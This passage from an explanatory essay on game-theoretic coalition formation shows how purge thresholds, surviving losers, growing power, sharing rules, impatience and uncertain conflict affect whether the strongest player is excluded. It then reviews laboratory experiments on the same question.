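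The same change can exclude the strongest player from a group of three. In a group with powers 3, 4 and 5, the 5 is safe under majority rule. If the threshold is 58%, the 3 and the 4 can remove the 5, because together they have 7 of the 12 units of power, or 58.3%. The 4 can't then remove the 3, because it has only 57.1% of the remaining power. The pair is therefore stable, so the 5 is excluded.

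Acemoglu and colleagues prove in the first part of Proposition 5 in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* that raising the threshold can make the ruling coalition smaller, both in members and in total power. A stricter rule for purges doesn't always protect more people, because it can also hold together small groups that would fall apart under majority rule, and those groups may then remove the rest. At 60%, the 3 and the 4 again fall short of the threshold, and the 4 and the 5 remove the 3 instead.

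### When losers keep their say

In the basic model, players who lose a vote cannot take part in later ones. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, compare this with a legislature, where parties outside the government keep their seats. In their model, play continues indefinitely, members of the current ruling coalition receive their shares in every period, and every player loses a small amount each time the coalition changes. In the version for non-democracies, only current members of the ruling coalition vote. In the democratic version, a proposal needs a majority of the power of all the original players, including those outside the government.

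With patient players, the non-democratic version gives the same kind of ruling coalition as the basic model. The democratic version gives the lightest winning coalition, whether or not its members would be safe if left alone together.

For the players with 3, 4, 5 and 10 units, that makes no difference to the strongest, who is still excluded. The other three have 12 units together, one fewer than the lightest winning coalition that includes the strongest player, which is the 3 and the 10.

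If the strongest player had 7.5 units instead of 10, it would join the ruling coalition. The total would be 19.5, so a coalition would need more than 9.75. The 3 and the 7.5 have 10.5 together, which is enough and is less than the 12 held by the trio of 3, 4 and 5. The 3 would therefore get 29% of the prize (3/10.5) instead of the 25% it would get in the trio, and the 7.5 would get 71%. If losers had no further say, the others would remove the 7.5, as Acemoglu and colleagues show with these same four numbers.

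The 3 accepts the 7.5 as a partner because the 4 and the 5 are still there. If the 3 and the 7.5 had eliminated them, the 7.5 would outweigh the 3 by more than two to one and would take everything. With the 4 and the 5 still voting, the 7.5 needs 9.75 units to drop its partner and has only 7.5. The 3 votes against the change, and so do the 4 and the 5, because they are already outside the government and would get no share from it but would lose a little from another upheaval. A strong player's rivals thus protect its junior partner as a court might, though they have no wish to help it.

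That protection holds only if the outsiders refuse to sell their votes. The contender with power 7.5 would need just one of them to join it, and the small loss from a change gives them little reason to turn down a bribe. The model excludes bribes because shares always follow power.

The table compares the two rules for a fourth player with power x beside the 3, the 4 and the 5.

| Power x | If losers are out for good | If losers keep their say |
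|---|---|---|
| Between 5 and 6 | Nothing | Nothing: the 4 and the 5 rule |
| Between 6 and 9 | Nothing | 67% to 75%, ruling with the 3 |
| Between 9 and 12 | Nothing | Nothing: the 3, the 4 and the 5 rule |
| Above 12 | Everything | Everything |

When rivals survive, the losing range splits into two parts with a profitable range between them. A player with 10 units would still do better with 8.9.

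The strongest of three players does worse when losers survive. When only the 3, the 4 and the 5 are present, the winning coalition with the least total power is the 3 and the 4. The 4 can't drop the 3 afterwards, because the 5 would join the 3 in voting against it, so the pair forms and excludes the 5. In the same way, the two weakest players rule in every group of three in which nobody has a majority. Under the harsher rule, the 5 keeps its place because the 3 fears being eliminated later, which can't happen here.

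The ruling coalition can therefore be broader in a dictatorship than in a democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that its total power is never lower in a dictatorship, though it may exclude some people who would rule in a democracy. They advise caution about this result because dictatorships often start with a narrower circle of contenders.

The result depends on whether losers keep their power, not on whether they survive. Acemoglu and colleagues also study players who lose their vote when they leave the ruling coalition but whom the rulers may invite back. In their examples, the outcomes are the same as when losers are eliminated permanently, and the player with power 7.5 is still excluded, because players without a vote can't protect anyone.

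### When winners grow stronger

Winners often gain guns, money and offices that make them stronger in the next contest. The economists Karl Jandoc and Ruben Juarez (2017) built this into the model by letting the winners' power increase with their share of the prize. Losers may also take part in later rounds. Jandoc's *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (2016) sets out the theory with a worked example.

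Four players have powers of 1, 1.5, 8 and 10. In every round the winning coalition divides a prize of 3 units, and each member adds its share to its power. To win, a coalition needs a majority of the power of those still in the game. The players care only about their position in the group that finally lasts. There are four cases, because the members may split the prize equally or in proportion to power, and the losers may be eliminated or survive with their power intact.

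| Split of the prize | Losers | Who can rule for good | Share of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to power | Eliminated | All four | 49% |
| Equal | Eliminated | 1.5, 8 and 10 | 33% |
| Equal | Survive | The 10 and one partner, such as the 8 | 50% |
| In proportion to power | Survive | No smaller group than all four | 49% if all four stay |

When the winners split the prize in proportion to their power and the losers are eliminated, growth doesn't change the ruling coalition, because it multiplies every winner's power by the same factor. Among players with power 10, 8, 1.5 and 1, no pair or trio lasts. The 10 outweighs any two partners, even the 8 and the 1.5, which total 9.5. In the trio without the 10, the 8 outweighs the 1.5 and the 1. All four therefore stay, as they would if power were fixed. Jandoc proves that in this case the ruling coalition is always the one the basic model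 gives. So the 3, the 4 and the 5 would still remove the 10, and a prize of 3 units would raise their power to 3.75, 5 and 6.25, leaving the balance among them unchanged.

If the prize is split equally and losers are eliminated, the players with powers 1.5, 8 and 10 can now remove the player with power 1 and stay together. Before the first prize, the strongest player has half a unit more power than its two partners combined. Each of the three then gains 1 unit, which brings them to 2.5, 9 and 11. The two partners now lead by half a unit, so the strongest player can't remove them. Their lead grows by 1 unit each round, because together they gain 2 units and the strongest player gains 1. After ten rounds the powers are 11.5, 18 and 20, and the strongest player faces a combined 29.5 units.

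Equal sharing thus makes a strong partner a safer ally over time. It works like a commitment, because a player who takes the same share as weaker allies keeps losing relative power to them. But this protects the allies only after the first payment. Jandoc's model does not test whether a coalition holds until the first prize has raised its members' power. If the 10 could attack between the purge of the 1 and that first payment, it would still have 10 units against 9.5, and its partners should have kept the 1.

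The size of the prize also matters. If it were 1.2 units instead of 3, each of the three would gain 0.4. The contender with power 10 would then have 10.4 against a combined 10.3 for the other two, and no trio would be safe.

When the winners split the gains equally and the losers survive, a pair is enough. If the 8 and the 10 rule together, each gains 1.5 units in the first round, which brings them to 9.5 and 11.5. The 1 and the 1.5 still hold 2.5 units between them, so the weaker partner and the two losers together have 12 units, against the stronger partner's 11.5. Both partners gain the same amount in every later round, so the stronger one always has half a unit less than the other three combined and never reaches a majority. Under Jandoc's general rule, the 10 could equally pair with the 1 or the 1.5. Every pair that can win includes the 10.

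If the winners split the prize in proportion to their power and the losers survive, no coalition smaller than all four players is stable. Suppose the players with power 1, 1.5 and 8 combine their 10.5 units to shut out the 10. The prize raises the 8 to about 10.3, while the 10 stays the same. The two small players would now get a larger share by joining the 10, which has become the weaker of the two strong players, so they switch. The next prize raises the 10 to about 12.3, which gives the small players the same reason to switch back. The cycle continues because whichever strong player has just won is now the stronger of the two.

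Jandoc shows that such a society can still settle if it fixes in advance a list of coalitions that may form, so that the permitted groups do not cut across one another. The players then have no other group to switch to. But a list that everyone respects is an institution, and the basic model assumes there are none.

The 10 is never permanently shut out in this example, but that is little evidence about the effect of growth. The 10 would also keep its place if power were fixed, because the 8 outweighs the two small players and they need the 10 to contain it. The players with 3, 4, 5 and 10 are a harder test.

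When the losers are excluded permanently, the 10 can rule with the 4 and the 5 if sharing the prize equally makes those two together stronger than the 10. The 10 starts 1 unit ahead of them combined, and each round of equal sharing cuts that lead by a third of the prize, so one round is enough if the prize is larger than 3 units. The 4 and the 5 would then each get a third of the prize whether they ruled with the 10 or the 3, so the theory doesn't determine which partner they choose. If the prize is smaller, they need the 3 as their partner, and the 10 is excluded.

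When losers survive and the prize is split equally, the 10 is always in the ruling coalition. Only pairs that include it have a majority, and each of the three weaker players prefers half of the prize in such a pair to a third in the trio of 3, 4 and 5. When shares are proportional to power instead, the 10 moves in and out of the coalition. The trio first excludes it and grows to 3.75, 5 and 6.25 after sharing a prize of 3 units. The smallest member then gets a larger share in a pair with the 10. After another round, the 10 has grown to about 12.2, and its partner gets a larger share by returning to the trio.

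### Equal shares without growth

The basic result holds under many other sharing rules, as long as members still prefer the coalition with the least total power. An equal split breaks that preference, because a member's share then depends on how many partners it has, not on how strong they are. This can help the strongest player even when nobody's power changes.

Jandoc gives an example with six players whose powers are 29, 26.5, 20, 2.499, 2.4 and 2.39, with losers eliminated and power fixed. The two groups that matter most are the three strongest players and the five players other than the strongest, and either group can hold together. When shares are proportional to power, the second-strongest player would get 35% in the group of three and 49% in the group of five, and the third-strongest would get 26% and 37%. They choose the group of five, and the strongest player gets nothing. When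 shares are equal, these two players each get a third in the group of three and a fifth in the group of five, so they choose the group of three, which includes the strongest player.

Under mixed rules, players can disagree about which coalition to form. If the members split 45% of the prize equally and the rest by power, the player with power 26.5 gets more in the group of five (36.1% against 34.3%), while the player with power 20 gets slightly more in the trio (29.6% against 29.5%). In this example, everyone concerned agrees on the trio once the equal part is at least 54% of the prize, and on the group of five while it is below 9%. Between those values they mostly disagree, and the theory gives no answer.

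When the players have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, an equal split alone doesn't bring the 10 into the ruling coalition. The 3, 4 and 5 are still the only group that can both win and last, because the 10 would dominate any two partners. An equal split changes which of the safe coalitions players prefer, but it doesn't make a dangerous partner safe unless the shares also add to power or the losers survive.

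### Impatient players

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that a junta tends to shrink to one man. In his account, one member gathers power and bids for sole rule. If he fails, the others remove him, and the process repeats with fewer members. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* as a reply. In their model, members who look ahead stop the process, because the weaker partner in any final pair can foresee that the stronger one would remove him.

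Their argument assumes that players are patient as well as farsighted. They prove that if players care very little about future periods, the ruling coalition always ends up as one person. In their example, the 3, the 4 and the 5 start out together. The 3 and the 4 remove the 5, and in the next period the 4 removes the 3. The 3 foresees this but values one good period above a lasting place in the coalition. If the 5 moves first and proposes to rule with the 3, the 3 refuses, because it expects an offer from the 4 later in the same period and would do better in that pair.

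The 3 can take 25% of the prize in every period, or 43% for one period and then nothing. Ignoring the small cost of changes, it chooses the 43% if it values each period at less than 5/12, about 42%, of the one before. A faction that expects to lose power soon for other reasons might well discount the future that steeply, but one that expects to last for decades, with payments every year, would not.

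Tullock's slide to one-man rule therefore returns, but the ruler need not be the strongest player. Among players with 3, 4, 5 and 10 units of power, very impatient players choose the lightest winning coalition at each step. The 3, the 4 and the 5 remove the 10. Then the 3 and the 4 remove the 5, and the 4 removes the 3 and rules alone, with less than a fifth of the original power. If the strongest player has 7.5 units instead of 10, it joins the 3 to remove the other two, then removes the 3 and rules alone.

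Players' patience affects which coalition forms only if those left out lose their say. In the democratic version, outsiders keep their votes, which protects the junior partner, so the lightest winning coalition forms whether players are very patient or very impatient.

The table shows how each change affects a contender with power 10 who faces contenders with powers 3, 4 and 5. Under the basic rules, the strongest contender gets nothing.

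| Assumption in the basic model | Change | Effect on the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough for a purge | A purge takes more than 60% | Gets in, with 59% of the prize |
| Losers have no further say | Losers keep their power and votes | Still out, though a 7.5 would get in with 71% |
| Power is fixed | Winners add shares in proportion to power | Still out |
| Shares follow power | Equal shares, with power fixed | Still out |
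| Power is fixed and shares follow it | Winners add equal shares to their power | Can get in beside the 4 and the 5 if the prize exceeds 3 units |
| Losers have no further say and shares follow power | Losers survive and shares are equal | Gets in, with half of the prize and one partner |
| Power is fixed and losers have no further say | Losers survive and winners add shares in proportion to power | Moves in and out, unless all four rule together |
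| Players are patient | Players care almost only about the present | Still out, though a 7.5 would end up ruling alone |

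## What happens when the outcome of a fight is uncertain?

In every version of the model so far, the side with more power is certain to win. Polborn and Polborn drop this assumption in a model of three players. An attacking side with power a beats a defending side with power d with probability

aᵐ / (aᵐ + dᵐ)

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how much an advantage in power raises the chance of winning. A side with twice its opponent's power wins 67% of the time when m is 1, 80% when m is 2 and 89% when m is 3. As m grows, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win.

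The three players' powers add up to 1, so each player's power is also its share of the prize if nobody fights. Two players can agree to attack the third, or one can attack another alone, leaving the remaining player to join either side or stay out. As in the basic model, losers are out for good and promises don't bind. A player starts or joins a fight by agreement if it expects a larger share than it would get in peace.

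### Why the last two always fight

When m is above 1, the stronger player's chance of winning exceeds its share of the two players' combined power. If a player with power 4 faces one with power 3 and m is 2, the stronger player has a 64% chance of winning but would get only 57% of the prize in peace, so it attacks. When m is below 1, the weaker player attacks because its chance of winning exceeds its share of power. Both players are indifferent between fighting and peace only when m is 1.

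Any fight among three players therefore leads to a single ruler. A player who joins a purge has to win two fights, the first alongside its partner and the second against it.

Peace among three players is impossible when m is below 1, because the weakest always gains by attacking both of the others. With powers of 3, 4 and 5 and m at 0.5, the weakest has a 29% chance of winning the three-way fight, compared with a peaceful share of 25%. Polborn and Polborn consider values above 1 more realistic and assume them in the rest of their analysis. Two players then have a better chance of winning together than the sum of their separate chances, so they defend together if someone attacks both.

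A player with more than half the power still gains by attacking the other two, but it can lose. With 55% of the power and m = 2, it wins 60% of the time, while under the basic rules it always wins and takes everything. If the strongest player has less than half the power, it never gains by fighting the other two together.

### Attacks by agreement

Suppose three players have shares of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, and m is 2. Under the basic rules this trio is stable, like the trio of 3, 4 and 5. With uncertain fights, the two weaker players together have a 74% chance of beating the strongest, and the weakest then has a 45% chance of beating its partner. Its chance of winning both fights is 0.336, which is better than the 0.30 share it gets in peace. The table shows each player's prospects under the possible agreements.

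| Who attacks | The 0.30 | The 0.33 | The 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| The 0.30 and 0.33 attack the 0.37 | 34% | 41% | 26% |
| The 0.30 and 0.37 attack the 0.33 | 32% | 20% | 49% |
| The 0.33 and 0.37 attack the 0.30 | 16% | 37% | 47% |

Every pairing benefits both attackers, and the model does not determine which one forms. But each of the two weaker players does best with the other as its partner. Polborn and Polborn prove more generally that any player willing to join the strongest would do at least as well by joining the other weak player against the strongest. The strongest is therefore the most likely victim when all three are nearly equal. The weakest would still join the attack when m is 8 but would refuse when m is 9, because its partner would then be too likely to win the second fight.

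The weakest player is more cautious when the gaps are wider. With shares of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 and m = 3, an attack on the strongest player would succeed 65% of the time, but the weakest would then have only a 16% chance against its partner. It refuses because its overall chance of winning would be 0.10, half of its peaceful share. The middle player also refuses to join the strongest against the weakest, since its chance would fall to about 0.32. No two players can agree on an attack.

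When the two weaker players can't agree, the strongest may still find a partner. In the trio of 3, 4 and 5 with m at 2, the 3 won't join the 4 against the 5, because its prospects would fall from 25% to 24%. But the 4 gains by joining the 5 against the 3, which raises its own prospects from 33% to 35% and the 5's from 42% to 55%. Uncertainty here helps the strongest player and endangers the weakest, who had been protected by the 4's fear of a later purge.

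### Attacks without agreement

Under the basic rules, the player with power 3 can keep the peace by voting no. In Polborn and Polborn's model, the player with power 4 can attack anyway, and the third player must choose between joining the fight and waiting to face the winner. It never joins the stronger side, because it could be eliminated in the first fight and, if it survived, would still have to face the stronger player in the second. By staying out, it avoids the first risk and may face the weaker player instead.

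This lets the middle player pressure the weakest into joining an attack on the strongest. When the shares are again 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 but m is 4, and the middle player attacks the strongest, the weakest has a 6.7% chance of becoming ruler if it joins the attack and 5.3% if it stays out. It would much rather have kept its 20% in peace, but it joins, which raises the attacker's prospects from 35% to 62%.

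Polborn and Polborn prove that, for any three unequal players none of whom has a majority, the middle player can gain by starting a war if m, which measures how reliably the stronger side wins, is high enough. With powers of 3, 4 and 5 and m at 20, the 4 ends up ruling alone more than 99% of the time. The stronger side almost always wins at that value, so the trio collapses mainly because one player can start a war without the others' consent. If outcomes were completely certain, the 3 would lose whichever side it took and have no reason to prefer either. Even the slightest uncertainty gives it a better chance in a final fight against the 4 than against the 5, so it sides with the 4.

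The strongest player can also attack alone, provided the third player stays out. Polborn and Polborn find that this happens only when m is between about 1.2 and 2. But their condition for the third player's choice contains an extra factor, twice the product of the two fighters' shares, that does not follow from the payoffs and makes the third player seem more willing to join than it is. Without this factor, the range still holds for attacks on the weakest player, but attacks on the middle player can also happen at higher values of m.

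With shares of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 and m at 3, the trio isn't safe even though no two players can agree on an attack. If the strongest player attacks the middle one, the weakest has a 10.5% chance of winning if it stays out and 10.2% if it helps the victim, so it stays out. The strongest then wins both fights 63% of the time, well above its peaceful share of 45%.

Polborn and Polborn conclude that stable trios are rare. They find none when m is below 1 and almost none when it is above 20. For values in between, they find a few, mostly where the two weaker players are together only slightly stronger than the strongest.

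Removing the extra factor makes stable trios even rarer. If the weakest player would join an attack on the strongest, the middle player starts one. If the weakest would stay out, the strongest can attack the middle player without facing both rivals at once, and it holds back only when two fights in a row are too risky. Stable trios then seem to exist only when m is between 1 and about 1.5. In one example, the shares are 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49, and m is 1.2. The strongest would have a 47% chance of beating both rivals one after the other, so it prefers to keep its 49% share.

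Even this may overstate how often peace lasts, because each player compares fighting with undisturbed peace. A player who expects the others to attack later might accept an alliance it would otherwise refuse. Polborn and Polborn show that if the order of moves is specified and each player gets at least one chance to start a conflict, no additional trios become stable.

### When fighting destroys part of the prize

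The prospect of a destructive war often favours peace between two players, but it can make conflict more likely among three. If the two players left after a purge would rather share than fight each other, a weak player has less to fear from its partner and more reason to join the purge.

Polborn and Polborn illustrate this with shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and m at 2.2. Each fight destroys a fraction of the prize equal to the weaker side's chance of winning, so an even fight destroys half the prize and a lopsided one destroys little. The strongest player attacks the weakest and wins 97% of the time, and the fight destroys only 3% of the prize. It then leaves the middle player alone, because a fight between them would destroy 38% of what remains. The strongest expects 52% of the original prize and the middle player 44%, both more than they would get in peace.

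They present this trio as stable when fighting is free, but they are wrong here too because of the extra factor. Without costs, the 0.5 player would attack the 0.4 player while the 0.1 player stayed out, and would win everything 60% of the time. Costs change the victim in this example from the middle player to the weakest.

The mechanism is sound, and it works even when the stronger side always wins. Suppose three players have powers of 10, 42 and 48, a stable trio under the basic rules. If each fight destroys 30% of the remaining prize, the 42 would no longer attack the 10 after they had removed the 48 together. It would already have 81% of what was left, and winning another fight would leave it with only 70%. The 10 therefore expects 13.5% of the original prize from the purge instead of 10%, and the 42 expects 56.5% instead of 42%, so both prefer to remove the strongest player.

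More simply, a risk-averse player may prefer a guaranteed 45% share to a 60% chance of getting everything, as Polborn and Polborn point out. This could deter the strongest player from a lone attack like the one above, which has a 63% chance of success.

### Choosing allies when peace is impossible

In some earlier models, the players must compete until one is left, and they choose only whom to fight beside. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) finds that two of three players ally only if their pooled strength counts for more than their separate strengths added together, which means that m is greater than 1 in the formula above.

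When m is exactly 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and an alliance doesn't change any player's overall chance. Suppose players with strengths 3 and 4 ally against a player with strength 5. The allies win 7/12 of the time, and the weakest player then beats its former ally 3/7 of the time. Its overall chance is therefore 3/12, the same as in a three-way fight. When m is above 1, Skaperdas finds that the two weaker players tend to ally against the strongest.

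*Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) reports an example in which three players have powers of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and m = 2. The two weaker players ally, and the final chances of winning are 42% for the strongest, 50% for the middle player and 8% for the weakest. The weakest holds 15% of the total power and would refuse the alliance if it could keep that share in peace, but it accepts because its chance in a three-way fight is only 6%.

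The choice of ally also depends on the formula for the chance of winning. In one alternative that Bloch discusses, a side with power y has a weight of e^(ky), so its chance depends on how many more units of power it has than its opponent, and the constant k sets how much each unit matters. The two weakest players ally only if k is large enough. With powers of 3, 4 and 5 and k at 0.27, the 4 has a 36.1% chance of winning if it allies with the 5 and a 35.8% chance if it allies with the 3. The 5 also does best with the 4, so the two strongest players ally instead of the two weakest allying against the 5.

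These models also fix how hard each player fights. *Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics 2002) instead lets players choose their effort, which reduces their payoff. An ally has two reasons to hold back: it can rely on its partner's effort, and winning only leads to another fight between the allies. The paper's numerical analysis finds no division of power among three players at which two of them both gain from an alliance. The player facing an alliance always benefits, because its opponents fight less hard. So when players choose their effort, the strongest would welcome an alliance of the other two, which is the coalition it has most reason to fear when effort is fixed.

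Other assumptions about effort make alliances possible again. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, find that they can form when the allies' efforts moderately complement each other, so that one ally's effort cannot fully replace the other's. Bloch also describes a model by Kovenock and Konrad in which players have limited budgets, the side that spends most always wins, and allies choose their spending jointly in the first fight. If the prize is worth 1 and the budgets are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.25, the strongest player expects a gain of 0.15 when everyone fights separately. If the two weaker players ally, the strongest expects nothing and the allies expect 0.05 each.

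### The strongest of four

With three players, uncertainty endangers a strongest player who was safe under the basic rules, but with four it can help one who had no hope under them. Tan and Wang's *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Rivalry* (1997) extends the contest without peace to four players. According to Bloch's summary, the three weaker players ally against the strongest if the strongest outweighs the two weakest combined, and otherwise two pairs form. Tan and Wang's later paper, *Coalition formation in the presence of continuing conflict* (2010), finds that the strongest usually pairs with the weakest against the two in the middle.

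In the group with strengths 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest contender outweighs the contenders with strengths 3 and 4 combined, so it faces the other three. It can now win, with a probability that depends on m.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that the 10 defeats the 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 41% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 14% |
| Outcome certain | 0% |

If the three allies win when m is 2, the 3 and the 4 turn on the 5. The overall chances are 14% for the 3, 25% for the 4 and 20% for the 5. The 5 would refuse to join the attack if it could, because it would have had 23% of the prize if all four had stayed at peace. Under the basic rules, it joins because the remaining trio is stable and gives it a lasting 42%. Chance can thus protect the strongest player because that player may win the fight and because its opponents may have no safe coalition afterwards.

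The contrast is even sharper when the players are nearly equal. Among players with 10, 11, 12 and 14 units, the basic rules exclude the 14. In the contest with m at 2, the 14 allies with the 10 against the other two and has a 35% chance of becoming the sole ruler, the highest of the four. The 12 won't join the 10 and the 11 against the 14, because those two would turn on it next. That would leave the 12 with a 21% chance of becoming the sole ruler, compared with 26% if it fights alongside the 11.

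Uncertainty also removes the sudden jump at a majority. In the contest with m = 2, a player fighting the 3, the 4 and the 5 together has a 49.6% chance of winning with 11.9 units and a 50.4% chance with 12.1, instead of 0% and 100%.

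## Do people shut out the strongest player in experiments?

In the models described so far, weaker players refuse a strong partner because they work out what it would do to them later. Ke and colleagues tested whether people reason this way in an experiment with 240 participants at Wuhan University in China, and many did, though far from all.

### A partner who can take everything

Each group had one strong player and three weak players, who had 4 votes each. The strong player had 7 votes in half of the sessions and 9 in the rest. A coalition with more than half of all the votes won a prize of 96 yuan, though only one randomly chosen round counted for payment. The two extra votes didn't change which coalitions could win, because either way the strong player needed just one weak partner, and the weak players could win without it only if all three joined.

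Ke and colleagues also varied when the winners divided the prize. In some sessions, players proposed a coalition and a binding split together, and the proposal took effect once every member had voted for it. In others, players formed a coalition first and voted on the split afterwards. That later vote could work like a second purge, because a split could leave some members with nothing. A split passed if everyone who would get a share voted for it and together they held more than two thirds of the coalition's votes.

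Under the two-thirds rule, a strong partner is dangerous with 9 votes but not with 7. In a two-person coalition, a player with 9 votes holds 9 of 13, or 69%, and can award itself the whole prize. With 7 votes it holds 7 of 11, or 64%, and needs its partner's agreement. Under a simple majority, 7 votes would also be enough to dominate. The three weak players are safe with one another because any two of them hold exactly two thirds of the trio's votes, and the rule requires more than two thirds.

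To predict the outcome, Ke and colleagues used the Shapley value, a measure of how often a player's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. By this measure, a weak player can expect half of the prize in a coalition with a partner who has 7 votes, nothing with a partner who has 9, and a third in a coalition of the three weak players. It should therefore join a partner with 7 votes and avoid one with 9. If the split is binding from the start, the strong player's extra votes should make no difference.

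In a third version, the split still came later, but players could attach messages to their coalition proposals and promise particular shares. Forty people played each of the six versions for 15 rounds. The computer reshuffled groups and roles before every round, so nobody could build a reputation for keeping promises.

| When players settled the split | Strong player's votes | How often the strong player was in the winning coalition | Strong player's average share of the prize | Weak partner's average share in a two-person coalition |
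|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the coalition | 7 | 86% | 57% | 34% |
| With the coalition | 9 | 95% | 64% | 32% |
| Afterwards | 7 | 93% | 48% | 49% |
| Afterwards | 9 | 49% | 32% | 26% |
| Afterwards, with messages | 7 | 91% | 56% | 38% |
| Afterwards, with messages | 9 | 40% | 25% | 29% |

With a binding split, the strong player did slightly better with 9 votes than with 7, though the difference could be chance. When the split came afterwards, the same two extra votes cut its chance of being in the winning coalition from 93% to 49%, and its average share from 48% to 32%. It would have gained by giving up two votes, as the paradox of power implies.

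This comparison isolates the fear of domination. If the weak players had merely disliked how much the strong player demanded, or that it had more votes, they would also have avoided the 9 when the split was binding. They didn't avoid all strong partners when the split came later, either. They readily joined the 7, which needed their consent, and got almost half of the prize.

### Promises and mercy

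Messages didn't help the player with 9 votes. Its chance of being in the winning coalition was 40% with messages and 49% without, a difference that could be chance. Weak players had good reason to discount what it wrote. In 59% of the messages where strong players named a split, the split was more generous than the one they proposed once the coalition had formed (61% for players with 7 votes and 56% for those with 9). On average, players with 9 votes asked for 49% of the prize in their messages and 70% afterwards.

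With 7 votes, messages lowered the average share of the strong player's partner from 49% to 38%, because weak players competed to be that partner by promising to accept less. Some weak players broke these promises, but the strong player risked little by believing them, because it could veto any split.

The theory predicts that the weak players will always exclude the 9 when the split is decided later. But 37% of the winning coalitions paired it with one weak player, and another 12% included it along with two or three. One reason is that many strong players were less ruthless than the theory assumes, and offered their partner nothing in only 43% of these pairs. The partners received 26% on average, which is less than the 33% they would have had in a coalition of weak players but much more than the nothing the theory predicts.

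The strong player also needed only one acceptance, while the weak coalition needed three votes at once. If each weak player independently backed that coalition 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

When there were no messages, weak players avoided a strong player with 9 votes, but it still earned more on average than a weak player did (32% against 23%). It would have been better off with 7 votes.

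Ke and colleagues tested the motive behind the elimination model, not its exact condition for exclusion. Their players faced only one later vote, with a higher threshold than the first. If a majority had instead been enough at every step, and the weak players' votes had differed very slightly, the three weak players would have stayed together and excluded the strong player whether it had 7 votes or 9.

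### Thinking one purge ahead

In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, Jandoc and Juarez (2019) had 132 University of Hawaii students play the elimination game itself. They played under majority rule in groups of three with powers of 20, 35 and 45, usually for a $5 prize shared in proportion to power. Participants changed roles and opponents from game to game.

The theory predicts that all three players stay, for the same reason that the 3, the 4 and the 5 do. The 20 would then get $1, the 35 $1.75 and the 45 $2.25.

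The theory did not predict that the strongest player would be left out in any treatment. The powers were the same in every session, and only the prize in the last game varied. Under majority rule, three players with unequal power never exclude the strongest if they look ahead, so a direct test of the strongest player's exclusion needs at least four players. Jandoc and Juarez tested whether people look one purge ahead, which the four-player result also requires.

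In about 30% of the early games and 40% of the later ones, all three players stayed in. More than half of the first few games ended with one player taking everything.

The prediction often failed because the 20 accepted a dangerous offer. When the 35 made the opening proposal, it suggested a pair with the 20 in 73% of cases, and 39% of those offers passed. The 20 would have received $1.82 if the pair had lasted, instead of $1 with all three. But the 35 later removed the 20 in 70% of the pairs formed this way.

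The 35 earned more from such offers, averaging $2.84 when it opened by proposing the pair and $1.80 when it proposed that everyone stay. So a minority of short-sighted players is enough to make the offer worthwhile, even for a proposer who understands the game perfectly. The equilibrium assumes that all players look ahead and expect the others to as well.

The refusals are better evidence of foresight. A 20 that cared only about its immediate share would have accepted the pair, but 61% of the 35's offers failed. However, a 20 that preferred to keep everyone in the game could also have refused, and Jandoc and Juarez say their design cannot fully separate the two motives.

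The other two players sometimes removed the 45, although in theory it is safe. Judging by how often people made and accepted opening proposals, this happened at the first step in about one game in five. In most of these cases, the 35 then removed the 20. The strongest player was excluded because a weak player failed to look ahead, unlike in the four-player model, where the weak players' foresight leads them to exclude it.

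The 20 also preferred the 35 to the 45 as a partner. Of its opening proposals, 34% were for a pair with the 35 and 6% for a pair with the 45. Jandoc and Juarez suggest that the weaker players were wary of the 45 because it could remove them later, but the 35 could remove the 20 just as easily. The 20's share of the prize explains the pattern better, since the 20 would get 36% in a pair with the 35 and 31% with the 45.

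People played closer to the theory with practice. Jandoc and Juarez compared each participant's choices with three styles of play. The share who came closest to the farsighted strategy rose from 41% in early games to 55% in later ones, while the share who came closest to the short-sighted strategy fell from 29% to 19%. The rest mostly played to exploit short-sighted opponents.

Higher stakes may also have led more groups to keep all three players. When the last game was worth $50, more than 60% of groups did so, compared with 40% when it was worth $5 or $20. But only 18 groups played for $50. A regression covering all the games finds that the $50 prize had an effect, while a simple comparison of sessions can't rule out chance.

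A few strong players also kept partners they could have removed. In the later games, when the 45 proposed a pair with the 20 and the proposal passed, the pair lasted about 60% of the time.

### Strength as weakness

Social psychologists have studied a similar exclusion in groups of three since the 1950s, and they call it the strength-is-weakness effect. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed that members of a trio want to control one another, that a stronger member can control a weaker one, and that allies add their strengths together.

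*On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) expresses this theory mathematically, measuring each member's power as its share of all the control in the group. Suppose three members have strengths of 3, 2 and 2. If a 2 allies with the 3, the 3 controls both of the others and the 2 controls only the outsider, so the 2 has one third of the control. If the two 2s ally, each controls the 3 and neither controls the other, so each has half, and the two weaker members therefore choose each other.

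With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the 3 does better with the 2 than with the 4. Caplow expected the 2 to ally with either the 3 or the 4, but his assumptions did not determine which, because the 2 has one third of the control with either partner. Caplow's reasoning resembles the fear of domination, but in his theory a weak ally accepts a lower rank in the coalition and does not expect to be purged later.

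The psychologists Vinacke and Arkoff tested the idea in 1957 with a modified version of the board game pachisi. In one version the three players had weights of 3, 2 and 2. Each player moved by the number on the die multiplied by their weight, so the strongest player always won unless two players combined their weights, which they could do only after agreeing on how to share the prize. The strongest player was in 29% of the coalitions, while each of the weaker players was in more than 85%.

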